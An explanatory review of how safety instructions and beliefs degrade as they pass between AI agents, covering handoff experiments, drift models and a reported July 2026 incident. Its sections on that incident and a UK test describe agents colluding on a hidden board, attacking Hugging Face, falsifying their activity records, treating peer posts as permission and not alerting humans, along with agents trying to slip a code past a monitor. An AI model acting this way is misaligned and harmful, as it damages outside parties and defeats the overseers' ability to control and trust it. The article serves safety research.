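| Fitted the restriction into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
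| Summarised repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summaries damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. A safe final action is therefore weak evidence that the message arrived intact. Models also differed widely in how often they chose forbidden actions. GPT-5.4 mini never did, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 58.3% of episodes when it reasoned before answering.

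These percentages do not show how often restrictions weaken in ordinary work. Sun and colleagues designed the handoff conditions to put pressure on the restriction, and told executors to treat the handoff as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding. The repeated summaries involved no separate agents, because a single model call wrote the whole chain.

Huang and colleagues did use separate agents. One agent, playing an engineer, interpreted a technical report on a product. An advertising designer wrote copy from that interpretation, and a product manager polished the copy without seeing the report. In 15 runs covering five products, GPT-5 compared the final advertisement with the report and scored the drift from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated). The average for each product was between 5.67 and 7.33, a part of the scale that covers omitted restrictions and serious inaccuracies.

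Huang and colleagues counted 61 distortions, of which 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations and five were misrepresentations or fabrications. They attribute the drift to the fact that the later agents could not read the report, but they did not test a version in which those agents could, or one in which a single agent wrote the advertisement. Since advertisements often exaggerate, some of the drift probably came from the task.

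### One instruction through four handoffs

In the following invented example, a person gives an agent a safety instruction, and after four handoffs another agent acts on what remains of it.

| Stage | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Do not restart the database until Priya confirms that tonight's backup is complete. | |
| Handoff 1 | Restart the database once Priya confirms that tonight's backup is complete. | The prohibition has become a task, with the same condition. |
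| Handoff 2 | Restart the database after tonight's backup. Priya is the contact for confirmation. | The restart no longer depends on Priya's confirmation. |
| Handoff 3 | Restart the database after tonight's backup. Contact Priya if there are any problems. | A stock phrase has replaced the request for confirmation. |
| Handoff 4 | Tonight: DB restart post-backup (P if issues). | A newcomer cannot tell who or what "P" is. |

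Suppose the backup stops halfway without raising an alarm. Under the original instruction, the database would keep running because Priya could not confirm the backup. But the last agent sees that the backup job has ended and restarts the database. Each version is a fairly natural summary of the one before, so a reviewer who compared only neighbouring messages could easily miss the change, though comparing the last message with the first would reveal it.

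### Why a chain can forget its first message

The stock phrase in the third handoff is an example of a message being pulled towards a model's habits. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that, under certain assumptions, this kind of pull eventually determines what a chain of learners believes.

In their model, every learner starts with the same prior, the probability it gives each possible interpretation before reading anything. Each learner reads the previous learner's message and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then picks an interpretation at random, in proportion to the updated probabilities, and writes a message based on it. All learners put interpretations into words in the same way, and any interpretation can eventually give way to any other. Under these assumptions, the chance that a learner far down the chain holds a given interpretation approaches that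 interpretation's prior probability, whatever the first message was.

For example, suppose agents expect 20% of rules to be binding and 80% to be advisory. An agent that considers a rule binding writes "must" 90% of the time and "should" otherwise. An agent that considers it advisory does the reverse. An agent that reads "must" then puts the probability that the rule is binding at 69%, because some advisory rules also contain that word. An agent that reads "should" puts the probability at 3%. The table shows how often an agent further down the chain treats the rule as binding.

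| Handoffs | If the first agent considered it binding | If the first agent considered it advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |

After ten handoffs, the first agent's view makes almost no difference. To see why the chain settles at the prior, let *P*(*h*) be the prior probability of interpretation *h*, and *P*(*d* | *h*) the chance that an agent with that interpretation writes message *d*. If agents at some point hold interpretations with exactly their prior probabilities, message *d* appears with probability

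Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h*) *P*(*d* | *h*) = *P*(*d*),

and the next agent holds interpretation *h*′ with probability

Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *P*(*d*) *P*(*h*′ | *d*) = *P*(*h*′).

Once the distribution of interpretations matches the prior, it therefore stays the same at every later handoff. Because any interpretation can change into any other, this is the only stable distribution, and the chain moves towards it from any starting interpretation.

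Clearer wording slows this drift but doesn't change where it ends. If agents choose the matching word 99% of the time, a rule that began as binding is still binding for 63% of agents after ten handoffs, but the figure keeps falling towards 20% with further handoffs.

The result requires that agents sometimes choose the less probable interpretation. If they always chose the more probable one, they would read every "must" as binding and every "should" as advisory, and the figure in the first example would settle at 50%. The result also requires that each agent sees only its predecessor's message, so it does not apply to agents that can read the original.

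### Telephone games with language models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed each of 20 texts written by people through chains of 50 agents running on the same model. All the agents in a chain had the same task, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tested six models, ran five chains for each combination of text, task and model, and measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. They relied on these measurements and did not assume that the models have priors, because a language model need not update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

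To measure the pull, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first:

final value = *a* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly leads to the value *a* / (1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. They measure its strength as 1 − |*s*|. With the invented values *a* = 6 and *s* = 0.5, the attractor is 12. A text with a difficulty of 20 would end the first chain at 16 and the next at 14.

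The pull toward attractors was strongest when agents continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell close to zero. Positivity changed little when agents only rephrased. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them.

Results after one step often predicted later results poorly. When agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. The strength measure is limited because a value of 1 means only that the first text does not predict the last, and the final texts could still differ widely. With both Llama 3 models, positivity split into two clusters, which a single attractor does not describe well.

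A text can keep its tone and length while its facts change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested for such changes by having two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate news articles, book summaries and film scripts from English into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged how many statements still agreed with the original.

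One article reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After the article had been translated into Thai and back ten times, it said that a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100 times, it said that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that was followed by an explosion. The number stayed the same, but its currency and its role in the story changed.

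When the Llama model translated news articles, factual accuracy fell about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French. In three further tests that mixed models as well as languages, accuracy fell fastest when each round passed through four other languages. After ten of these rounds, or 50 translations, accuracy was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 100 rounds it was 0.04. Facts also changed when models rephrased text in English, even though they were told to preserve the full meaning.

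These experiments used older or smaller models, but some newer models also return to familiar forms. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini repeatedly altered a computer program for 300 steps, with nothing rewarding one version over another. Most chains kept revisiting a small number of programs and structures. This tendency varied in strength with the model and the prompt.

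### How one chance word becomes evidence

An agent that is undecided between two terms still has to write one of them, and its reader cannot see the indecision. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) shows how this can shift a whole group's usage by chance. Tanaka calls the process memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene variant can become common by chance.

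In Tanaka's model, each agent gives every label a probability. A random speaker picks a label according to its probabilities, and a random listener moves its own probabilities a fraction *α* of the way towards the label it hears. Suppose each agent is equally likely to call an alert "urgent" or "critical", and *α* is 0.2. A listener that hears "urgent" raises its probability of using "urgent" from 50% to 60%. When it later says "urgent", another agent treats this as further evidence, although both messages trace back to one arbitrary choice.

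The first speaker could just as easily have said "critical", so neither word gains on average across many groups. But within each group, chance shifts build up until nearly everyone uses the same word. If agents sent their exact probabilities instead of a single word, an evenly divided group would stay evenly divided.

A slight bias competes with this luck. If *N* is the number of agents, *m* the number of labels sampled for each message and *h* the bias towards one label, that label wins with a probability of about

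1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*mNh*/*α*</sup>).

With *h* = 0.01, an evenly divided agent says the favoured word 50.25% of the time. With *α* = 0.2 and one word per message, that word wins in about 60% of groups of 8, 98% of groups of 80 and practically all groups of 800.

Tanaka found this pattern with GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". In groups of 8, the winning word varied from run to run, while in groups of 800 "Cat" won consistently. The pattern helps explain why larger groups were more predictable in the naming game, where agents also settled on arbitrary words. With both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of exchanges agents needed to agree grew roughly with the square of the group's size.

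When GPT-4o speakers sent *m* sampled labels instead of one, the early random movement shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*m*. Chance therefore has less influence when messages show an agent's uncertainty. The experiment also shows that agreement alone is poor evidence that agents have pooled what they know. It does not show how far chance can move a group that has evidence about what a term should mean, because Tanaka's task had no correct label and agents earned no reward for agreeing.

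### Shorthand that outsiders cannot read

Agents can develop shorthand without misunderstanding each other. One agent shortens a long phrase, its partner understands because the full phrase is still in its context, and both start using the short form. Once they have summarised their contexts, the full phrase may no longer appear in any notes, and a new agent or a human overseer sees only the abbreviation.

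There is little experimental evidence on how readily this happens. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), pairs of language models communicated in an invented language that began as random words, and they made it more regular over time. The experiment also included six chains of eight generations, in which each new generation learned part of the previous one's language. In one language from the paper, which describes groups of coloured shapes, words for two shapes end in "-pepi" and words for three end in "-pitite". A reader without the vocabulary could not understand these words, but the regular endings would make the language easier to work out. The models had to use invented words from the start, so the experiment does not show agents drifting away from English.

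Huang and colleagues tested whether agents could invent a code to evade a monitor. An encoder had to convey the number 35,000 to a decoder while a regulator blocked any message that contained numerical information. After each message that got through, the decoder told the encoder whether it had found the number. In ten runs of ten rounds each, the decoder never found it. The regulator blocked the encoder's obvious hints, and the rest were too vague for the decoder to use. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, and ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

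In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) raise the more radical possibility that models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and that these spread between agents while readable messages only partly reveal them. They have not tested this hypothesis with groups of agents. The message formats that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, covered in the next section, are better evidence that working agents can create their own conventions.

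### Keeping messages close to the original

Less randomness slowed drift in the translation chains. Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate 30 news articles into French and back at different temperature settings. At a temperature close to zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. A model with almost no randomness translates the same text the same way each time, so once a text comes back unchanged, it will probably stay unchanged in later rounds, along with any errors from the first rounds. More restrictive translation instructions also preserved more facts.

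Fixed formats help if they include a field for the information that matters and the agent fills it in correctly. Wang and colleagues tested a field that listed who was allowed to see a private fact. Neither of the two main models leaked the fact in any of 48 trials when the researchers filled in the field correctly, but leaks rose to 44 of 48 when they entered the wrong audience.

Sun and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs by adding four items from the original record: a label telling the agent to stop, the missing requirement, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. The repair reduced the share of runs in which executors chose a forbidden action from 85.2% to zero. Telling executors to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6%, but left the handoff unchanged, so another agent reading it without that instruction could still choose a forbidden action.

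*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for going back to the original. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. A single agent played eight times and kept its whole history, while in a separate chain, eight agents played once each and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. The chain's eighth player did only about as well as the single agent had done after four games. The length limit does not explain all of this gap, because a note of the same length written by someone who knew the rules let a model win 95.8% of games, compared with 0.6% without a note.

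A chain whose members could read the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not in itself cause the loss. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. When Liu let each writer read the records of all earlier games but kept the 300-character limit on notes, the stronger models recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where chains lost most. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes covered 47% of the rules instead of 24%. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list made little difference. Some rules become apparent only after several games, so an agent that has seen one game and a short note may not yet know what to pass on.

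Giving every agent the full record means each one has more to read. A method that requires less reading is to extract the requirements once and pass on an exact list. Chen and colleagues had a coordinating agent quote each requirement word for word and add a condition that a program could check against the final decision. Without an attacker, this did no better than an ordinary structured handoff. With the model gpt-oss-20b, the final decision broke a requirement in 11.1% of runs using the checkable list and 2.8% using the ordinary format, though the researchers did not test this difference statistically. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the agent's list with a correct one removed all the remaining violations. The first agent had made the errors when it read the request, and every later agent received an exact copy of them.

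## The July 2026 case in which about 1,200 agents began to cooperate

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Over five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to cooperate or to attack anyone.

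In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't give access to the flag. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

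*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents influenced one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August.

### One request for help

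Agents had started leaving one another messages two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training on 12 May could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own. A security alert led staff to one such message board on 27 June, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff saw no need to stop the test. Heavy use by agents then crashed the store, and OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased the messages.

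Testing resumed the next day. The table gives the main events that followed, using the times that Wijk and colleagues reconstructed.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task posts a request for ideas |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, about 09:00 | A newcomer with the same task and a larger budget begins to take over as coordinator |
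| 10 July | Some agents try to get private data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 04:40 | One agent succeeds, and another later repeats the feat and posts it |
| 11 July, 06:00 | The number of agents in the attack is climbing fast |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Most messages on the board concern the attack |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop running at once, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the agents that remain |

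In the first three hours, the number of agents posting doubled about every half hour. It then grew much more slowly, reaching 76 after six hours, and rose again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

Erasing the first board did not solve the problem. OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when agents were using that board, and some of the training rewarded improvised communication. The July agents could not read the old messages, but they needed little prompting to start a new board.

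### A mistaken belief about the scoring

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the specified weakness. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to make their flags appear legitimate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that none of this work improved their scores.

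The belief spread partly through a handover. The agent that had started the board was running low on budget when a newcomer with the same task arrived. It sent the newcomer its notes and said that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that how an agent got its flag would count. While the newcomer was active, it sent out about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board, most of them for projects to get round this imagined check. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

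This looks like an information cascade, but it is not a clean example, because the paper was real evidence and an agent could reach the same wrong conclusion by reading it independently. The published record doesn't show how many agents did so and how many took the claim from the board.

The same agents did correct a different mistake. Their virtual computers sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that the computers were running out of memory. The theory lost support after agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. The agents could not correct their belief about scoring this way, because each one stopped running when it submitted its answer and so could not tell the others its score.

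### From one in five to nine in ten

The belief about scoring also gave agents a reason to attack Hugging Face, since they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues tracked 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of them were taking part when one agent first obtained private data from Hugging Face's servers. After a second agent reproduced this and posted the result, the share rose to more than 90%, an increase of at least 370 agents. Some may have joined only briefly.

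The posted success probably explains the rise. New arrivals cannot explain it, because all 533 agents were already on the board. The posted success gave every reader a method that worked, which made joining more attractive regardless of what others did. As more agents joined, their number may also have persuaded others, and only this second effect is conformity.

The agents' stated reasons mostly fit the first explanation. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could assign several motives to each agent. It found that 97 joined for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 because of another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 to help other agents.

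No category covered agents that joined simply because others had, so these figures do not show how often that reason alone persuaded an agent. Peers' behaviour did play a part in at least one case. An agent that recognised the attack as outside its task reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent also gave its impossible task as a reason. Stated reasons are an imperfect guide, since the models that Weng and colleagues tested often failed to acknowledge a majority's influence.

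A discovery seems to have been more likely to spread if other agents could easily reuse it. At least three agents apparently found a way to falsify parts of their own activity records before a later agent whose version spread. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds after doing so, and the other two do not seem to have posted anything ready to use. The later agent posted a package that others could run, and by the end of 9 July at least 30 agents had falsified a record. The order of these discoveries is uncertain because it depends on reconstructed times.

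Some agents treated messages from other agents as permission. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it considered the next step unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority to approve anything.

Restraint could spread in the same way. When an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. The objecting agent's name on the board suggests that it was the one whose success had set off the rush into the attack.

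A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found no agent that alerted a person, though between three and six considered it.

The attack ended mainly because so many agents stopped running early on 12 July, not because they changed their minds. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down. Interest had also fallen because the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

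### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Many projects on the board needed agents to risk crashing their own runs and failing their tasks. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. In one early case, an agent agreed to test whether it could force its computer to restart. It never reported back, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

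Agents also looked for volunteers among those they called "poisoned", meaning agents that had already seen the flag for their task. They assumed the scorer would find this in a poisoned agent's record and fail it, so such an agent seemed to have little to lose by volunteering. In fact, a poisoned agent could have submitted its flag and passed, so volunteering meant giving up much more than the agents believed.

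Social pressure also played a part. One agent promised to risk its run, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but later tried to postpone the experiment for two hours. Another agent told it to keep its word because the result would save "hundreds". The first agent wrote that its "gut" was against the idea but that fairness required it to go ahead, and it appears to have done so. A different agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to sacrifice its run. It objected that this would forfeit its own chance, then agreed, reasoning that its chance was probably close to zero anyway.

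Not every agent put the group first. The agent that had proposed an early series of risky experiments cancelled its own a few minutes before submitting its answer, because the danger to its task seemed too great. Agents that cared only about their own scores would be expected to use the others' work and contribute nothing, but Wijk and colleagues saw none trying to do this. Most shared what they found even when doing so didn't help them.

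### Inboxes, holds and vetoes

The agents had no agreed way of using the board at first, and its records show several conventions forming. The first agent began its request with "zz", which put the request at the top of the list other agents saw. Others copied this so consistently that the investigators could later use the prefix to pick out messages from about 20 million entries.

Agents took longer to adopt personal inboxes. One agent created and announced an inbox at 21:13 on 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too crowded. A few minutes after that, it looked for an inbox belonging to an agent with the same task, found none and posted to the main list as before. About five hours later, the agent it had been trying to reach left a message in the new inbox, and by 11 July that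 agent had its own inbox.

The earliest clear case of copying that investigators found came about eight hours after the second invention. An agent inspected a newly created inbox and made one for itself, reasoning that this would give it fewer entries to search. That inbox eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes.

An inbox is useless until another agent writes to it, which may be why the first attempt failed. The naming-game experiments don't capture this kind of failure, because their agents must choose a word at every meeting and cannot ignore a proposal. The inbox succeeded partly through imitation and partly because it had a practical advantage over the crowded main list.

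Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work, with mixed results. In one team, a file that only one agent was supposed to update vanished, and that agent didn't respond. A teammate recalled how another agent had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The file's owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Elsewhere, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a riskier plan. Another complained that somebody had changed its work despite its HOLD.

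On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began adding digital signatures to important messages. At least 19 did so that day, signing 429 messages in total, though one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A later group of agents found the board and also began signing messages, so the convention outlasted some of the agents that introduced it.

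The messages were also hard for outsiders to read. In the first request, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", an agent sought ideas about a task called PhaseOne, where the program never used the output of the faulty code. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project and only later realised that it was an agent's name. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks.

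### What else could explain it

Impossible tasks are the most obvious rival explanation. OpenAI found 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Some of them might have looked for ways to cheat without encouragement. On 8 May, before the first known message between agents, a lone agent with a blocked task had tried to get round its internet restrictions.

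Training is another possible cause. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and it believes some of them extended this habit to improvised channels. During one training run for the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The same training could have made agents readily accept assignments instead of putting their own task first. Anderson suspects Anthropic trains its models similarly, and argues that strong deference to a group's goals makes large-scale collusion more likely.

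The 1,200 agents on the board were also an unusual group. They made up no more than 6% of the at least 20,000 agents running, and most found the board while looking for ways to cheat. Anderson suggests that they may have been easier to influence because the messages justified what they were already doing. The 90% participation rate is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages. The working conditions were unusual too, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. It later found that giving agents the software and standing instructions used in its products could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

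These explanations account better for which agents joined the board than for what happened there on 11 July. The 533 agents already had their tasks, their training and any inclination to cheat when only a fifth of them were attacking Hugging Face. The most likely reason that most of the others joined the attack is what they read that morning. But the record can't show whether 400 agents each reacted to the same post or whether agents reacted to one another's decisions to join. To find out, someone would have to rerun the test and show some agents the discovery while hiding how many others were using it.

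### An investigation done largely by AI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could read only a fraction themselves, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Some of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

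The main numbers are more reliable than the accounts of motive. In a random sample of 100 messages, the analysis traced 93 to the exact action that sent them, which suggests that the transcripts cover nearly all the activity on the board. The times are estimates, but their median error when checked against known times was about 12 seconds, far too small to produce a rise that took hours. The investigators had no time to check in detail how the 100 agents' motives were classified. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

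OpenAI also limited the outside team's investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The team's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence that training contributed comes from OpenAI alone.

### Mythos 5 agents in a British test

A smaller case that same month involved another company's model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

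In one run, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent had published its login details so that other agents could use them. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, agents in separate runs then used a shared folder as a message board, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over the same account. If so, the influence passed between models from rival companies and cannot be explained by the agents running on the same model.

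The conditions were unusual, as they were at OpenAI. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and an error in some runs led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI also found unauthorised behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so apparently impossible tasks do not fully explain the behaviour.

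## Telling mutual influence from shared training

Agents can agree without reading each other's output. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model worked on a computer game. Each could open a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code store, and 18 of them named theirs "mvp-game-loop". They probably didn't copy each other, because they all started at once. Copies of one model that read the same prompt often make the same choice, even when they could have chosen almost anything.

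In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. The title appeared in separate runs, whose agents could not see one another's work. The cause is less clear in another case, where Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, so some may have got the idea from others.

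### Why similarity alone can do damage

In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This didn't require any agent to copy another. Each agent made the same choice, which was harmful only because the others made it too.

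*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation outside the laboratory, in which many people's assistants may call the same online service without knowing of one another. If most of them call it as often as they can, the service slows down for everyone. Programs gathering training data for AI companies have already accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

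Shared habits also reduce the benefit of asking several agents. If 25 agents that are each right 70% of the time always give the same answer, their majority is also right only 70% of the time, though the unanimous vote makes it look more reliable. The majority of 25 independent agents with the same individual accuracy would be right 98% of the time.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put this into a formula. Let *σ*² be the variance of one agent's error and *ρ* the average correlation between two agents' errors. The variance of the average error of *N* agents is

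(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, so the second term is a floor on the variance of the average. To estimate it, the researchers asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market situations, then removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and the floor was 0.010. Averaging any number of such models therefore reduces the variance by about half at most, which is what averaging two independent models would achieve.

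More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while sharing a developer made no detectable difference. Both findings are tentative. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence, and only a few pairs can have shared a developer.

### A market that believed the same commentary

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which the true value of an asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language-model agents, all running on the same model, and the rest bought and sold at random. When information was accurate, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of agents rose, because the agents behaved alike and all pushed the price in the right direction.

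In a second version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. The random traders' errors mostly cancelled out, whereas the agents' errors all had the same source. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 42% of trades moved the price towards the true value.

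The size of this effect is uncertain because each condition had only three runs. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result may reflect obedience more than misjudgement. The agents had some influence on one another too, because each saw prices that the others had moved. Measuring how much this added to the effect would require giving the same comments to agents that saw a fixed series of prices.

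### Sixty per cent apart, eighty-five per cent together

The basic way to separate influence from similarity is to run the same agents with and without access to each other's answers. Suppose 60% choose the same option without access and 85% do with it. Interaction then accounts for at most 25 percentage points of the agreement, because the agents reach 60% in isolation.

The contribution of interaction may be smaller, since agents who see each other's answers also have more text to read and may answer several times instead of once. Either change can move copies of one model in the same direction. In Chuang and colleagues' study, agents drifted towards the truth under repeated questioning even when they never talked. Experimenters can correct for this by adding a third condition, in which they question isolated agents as often as the interacting ones and give them irrelevant messages of the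 same length. If 70% of these isolated agents agree, the estimated effect of interaction falls from 25 points to 15.

A difference in agreement is also a poor measure of how many agents changed their minds. If 60% of isolated agents chose option A and 85% of connected agents chose option B, agreement rose by only 25 percentage points, but at least 45 agents in every hundred must have chosen differently because of the new conditions. The experimenter therefore has to record which option won as well as the size of the majority.

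Treating each agent as an independent observation can make the result look more certain than it is. A hundred isolated agents give a hundred separate answers, so the 60% is accurate to within about 10 points. But connected agents may all have followed the same early answer, which makes a hundred of them statistically closer to a single observation. The experiment therefore needs many separate groups.

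If some of those groups settle firmly on A and others on B under identical conditions, a shared preference cannot explain the difference, because every group has it. If all groups settle on the same answer, that result alone cannot show whether the agents influenced one another. Agents in the naming game clearly did, yet with two of the models all 40 groups ended on the letter M.

### Changing one condition at a time

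Pierucci and colleagues propose finding the cause of a pattern by changing one feature of the interaction and keeping the rest the same. They suggest changing what agents can see, the order of turns, how much agents remember, or how similar the agents are.

*Hiding outputs* is the most direct test, but it works only if the agents are isolated, which OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were not. Shared files, prices and queues can carry traces of other agents' behaviour, so an experimenter has to check for these traces before calling a group isolated.

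*Shuffling the order* of turns shows whether the outcome depends on who goes first. If the group's answer changes with the first speaker's answer, later agents are probably responding to earlier ones. Shuffling the options separately for each agent also helps, because copies of a model may all favour the option listed first. Pierucci and colleagues used reshuffling to separate the effect of an item's position in a news feed from the effect of its likes.

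*Cutting memory* tests whether the pattern depends on what agents have stored about earlier rounds. If the pattern persists without memory, it may still come from mutual influence, as it did among De Marzo and colleagues' agents, which had no memory.

*Mixing models* should reduce agreement that comes from shared training. On its own, though, this test is ambiguous, because the new models may also be harder or easier to sway. The solution is to test the mixed group in isolation as well, as in this invented example:

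| Group | Agreement when isolated | Agreement when connected |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 60% | 85% |
| Several models | 40% | 65% |

Seeing one another raises agreement by 25 points in both groups. Mixing models lowered agreement by 20 points because it removed shared habits. The agents remained just as responsive to each other, though someone who compared only 85% with 65% could easily have concluded that they had become less so. If capable models from rival companies resemble one another, as Ross and colleagues' panel suggests, a mixed group may keep much of its agreement even when its agents can't see one another.

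The same logic applies to behaviour other than agreement. Tran and Yu, for example, force one seller to cut its price to see whether its rival reacts.

### Growing a pattern to explain it

Pierucci and colleagues build these tests into a five-stage method they call generative safety. The table shows how the method applies to a hypothetical team of agents that review code and sometimes all approve the same faulty program.

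| Stage | What researchers do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
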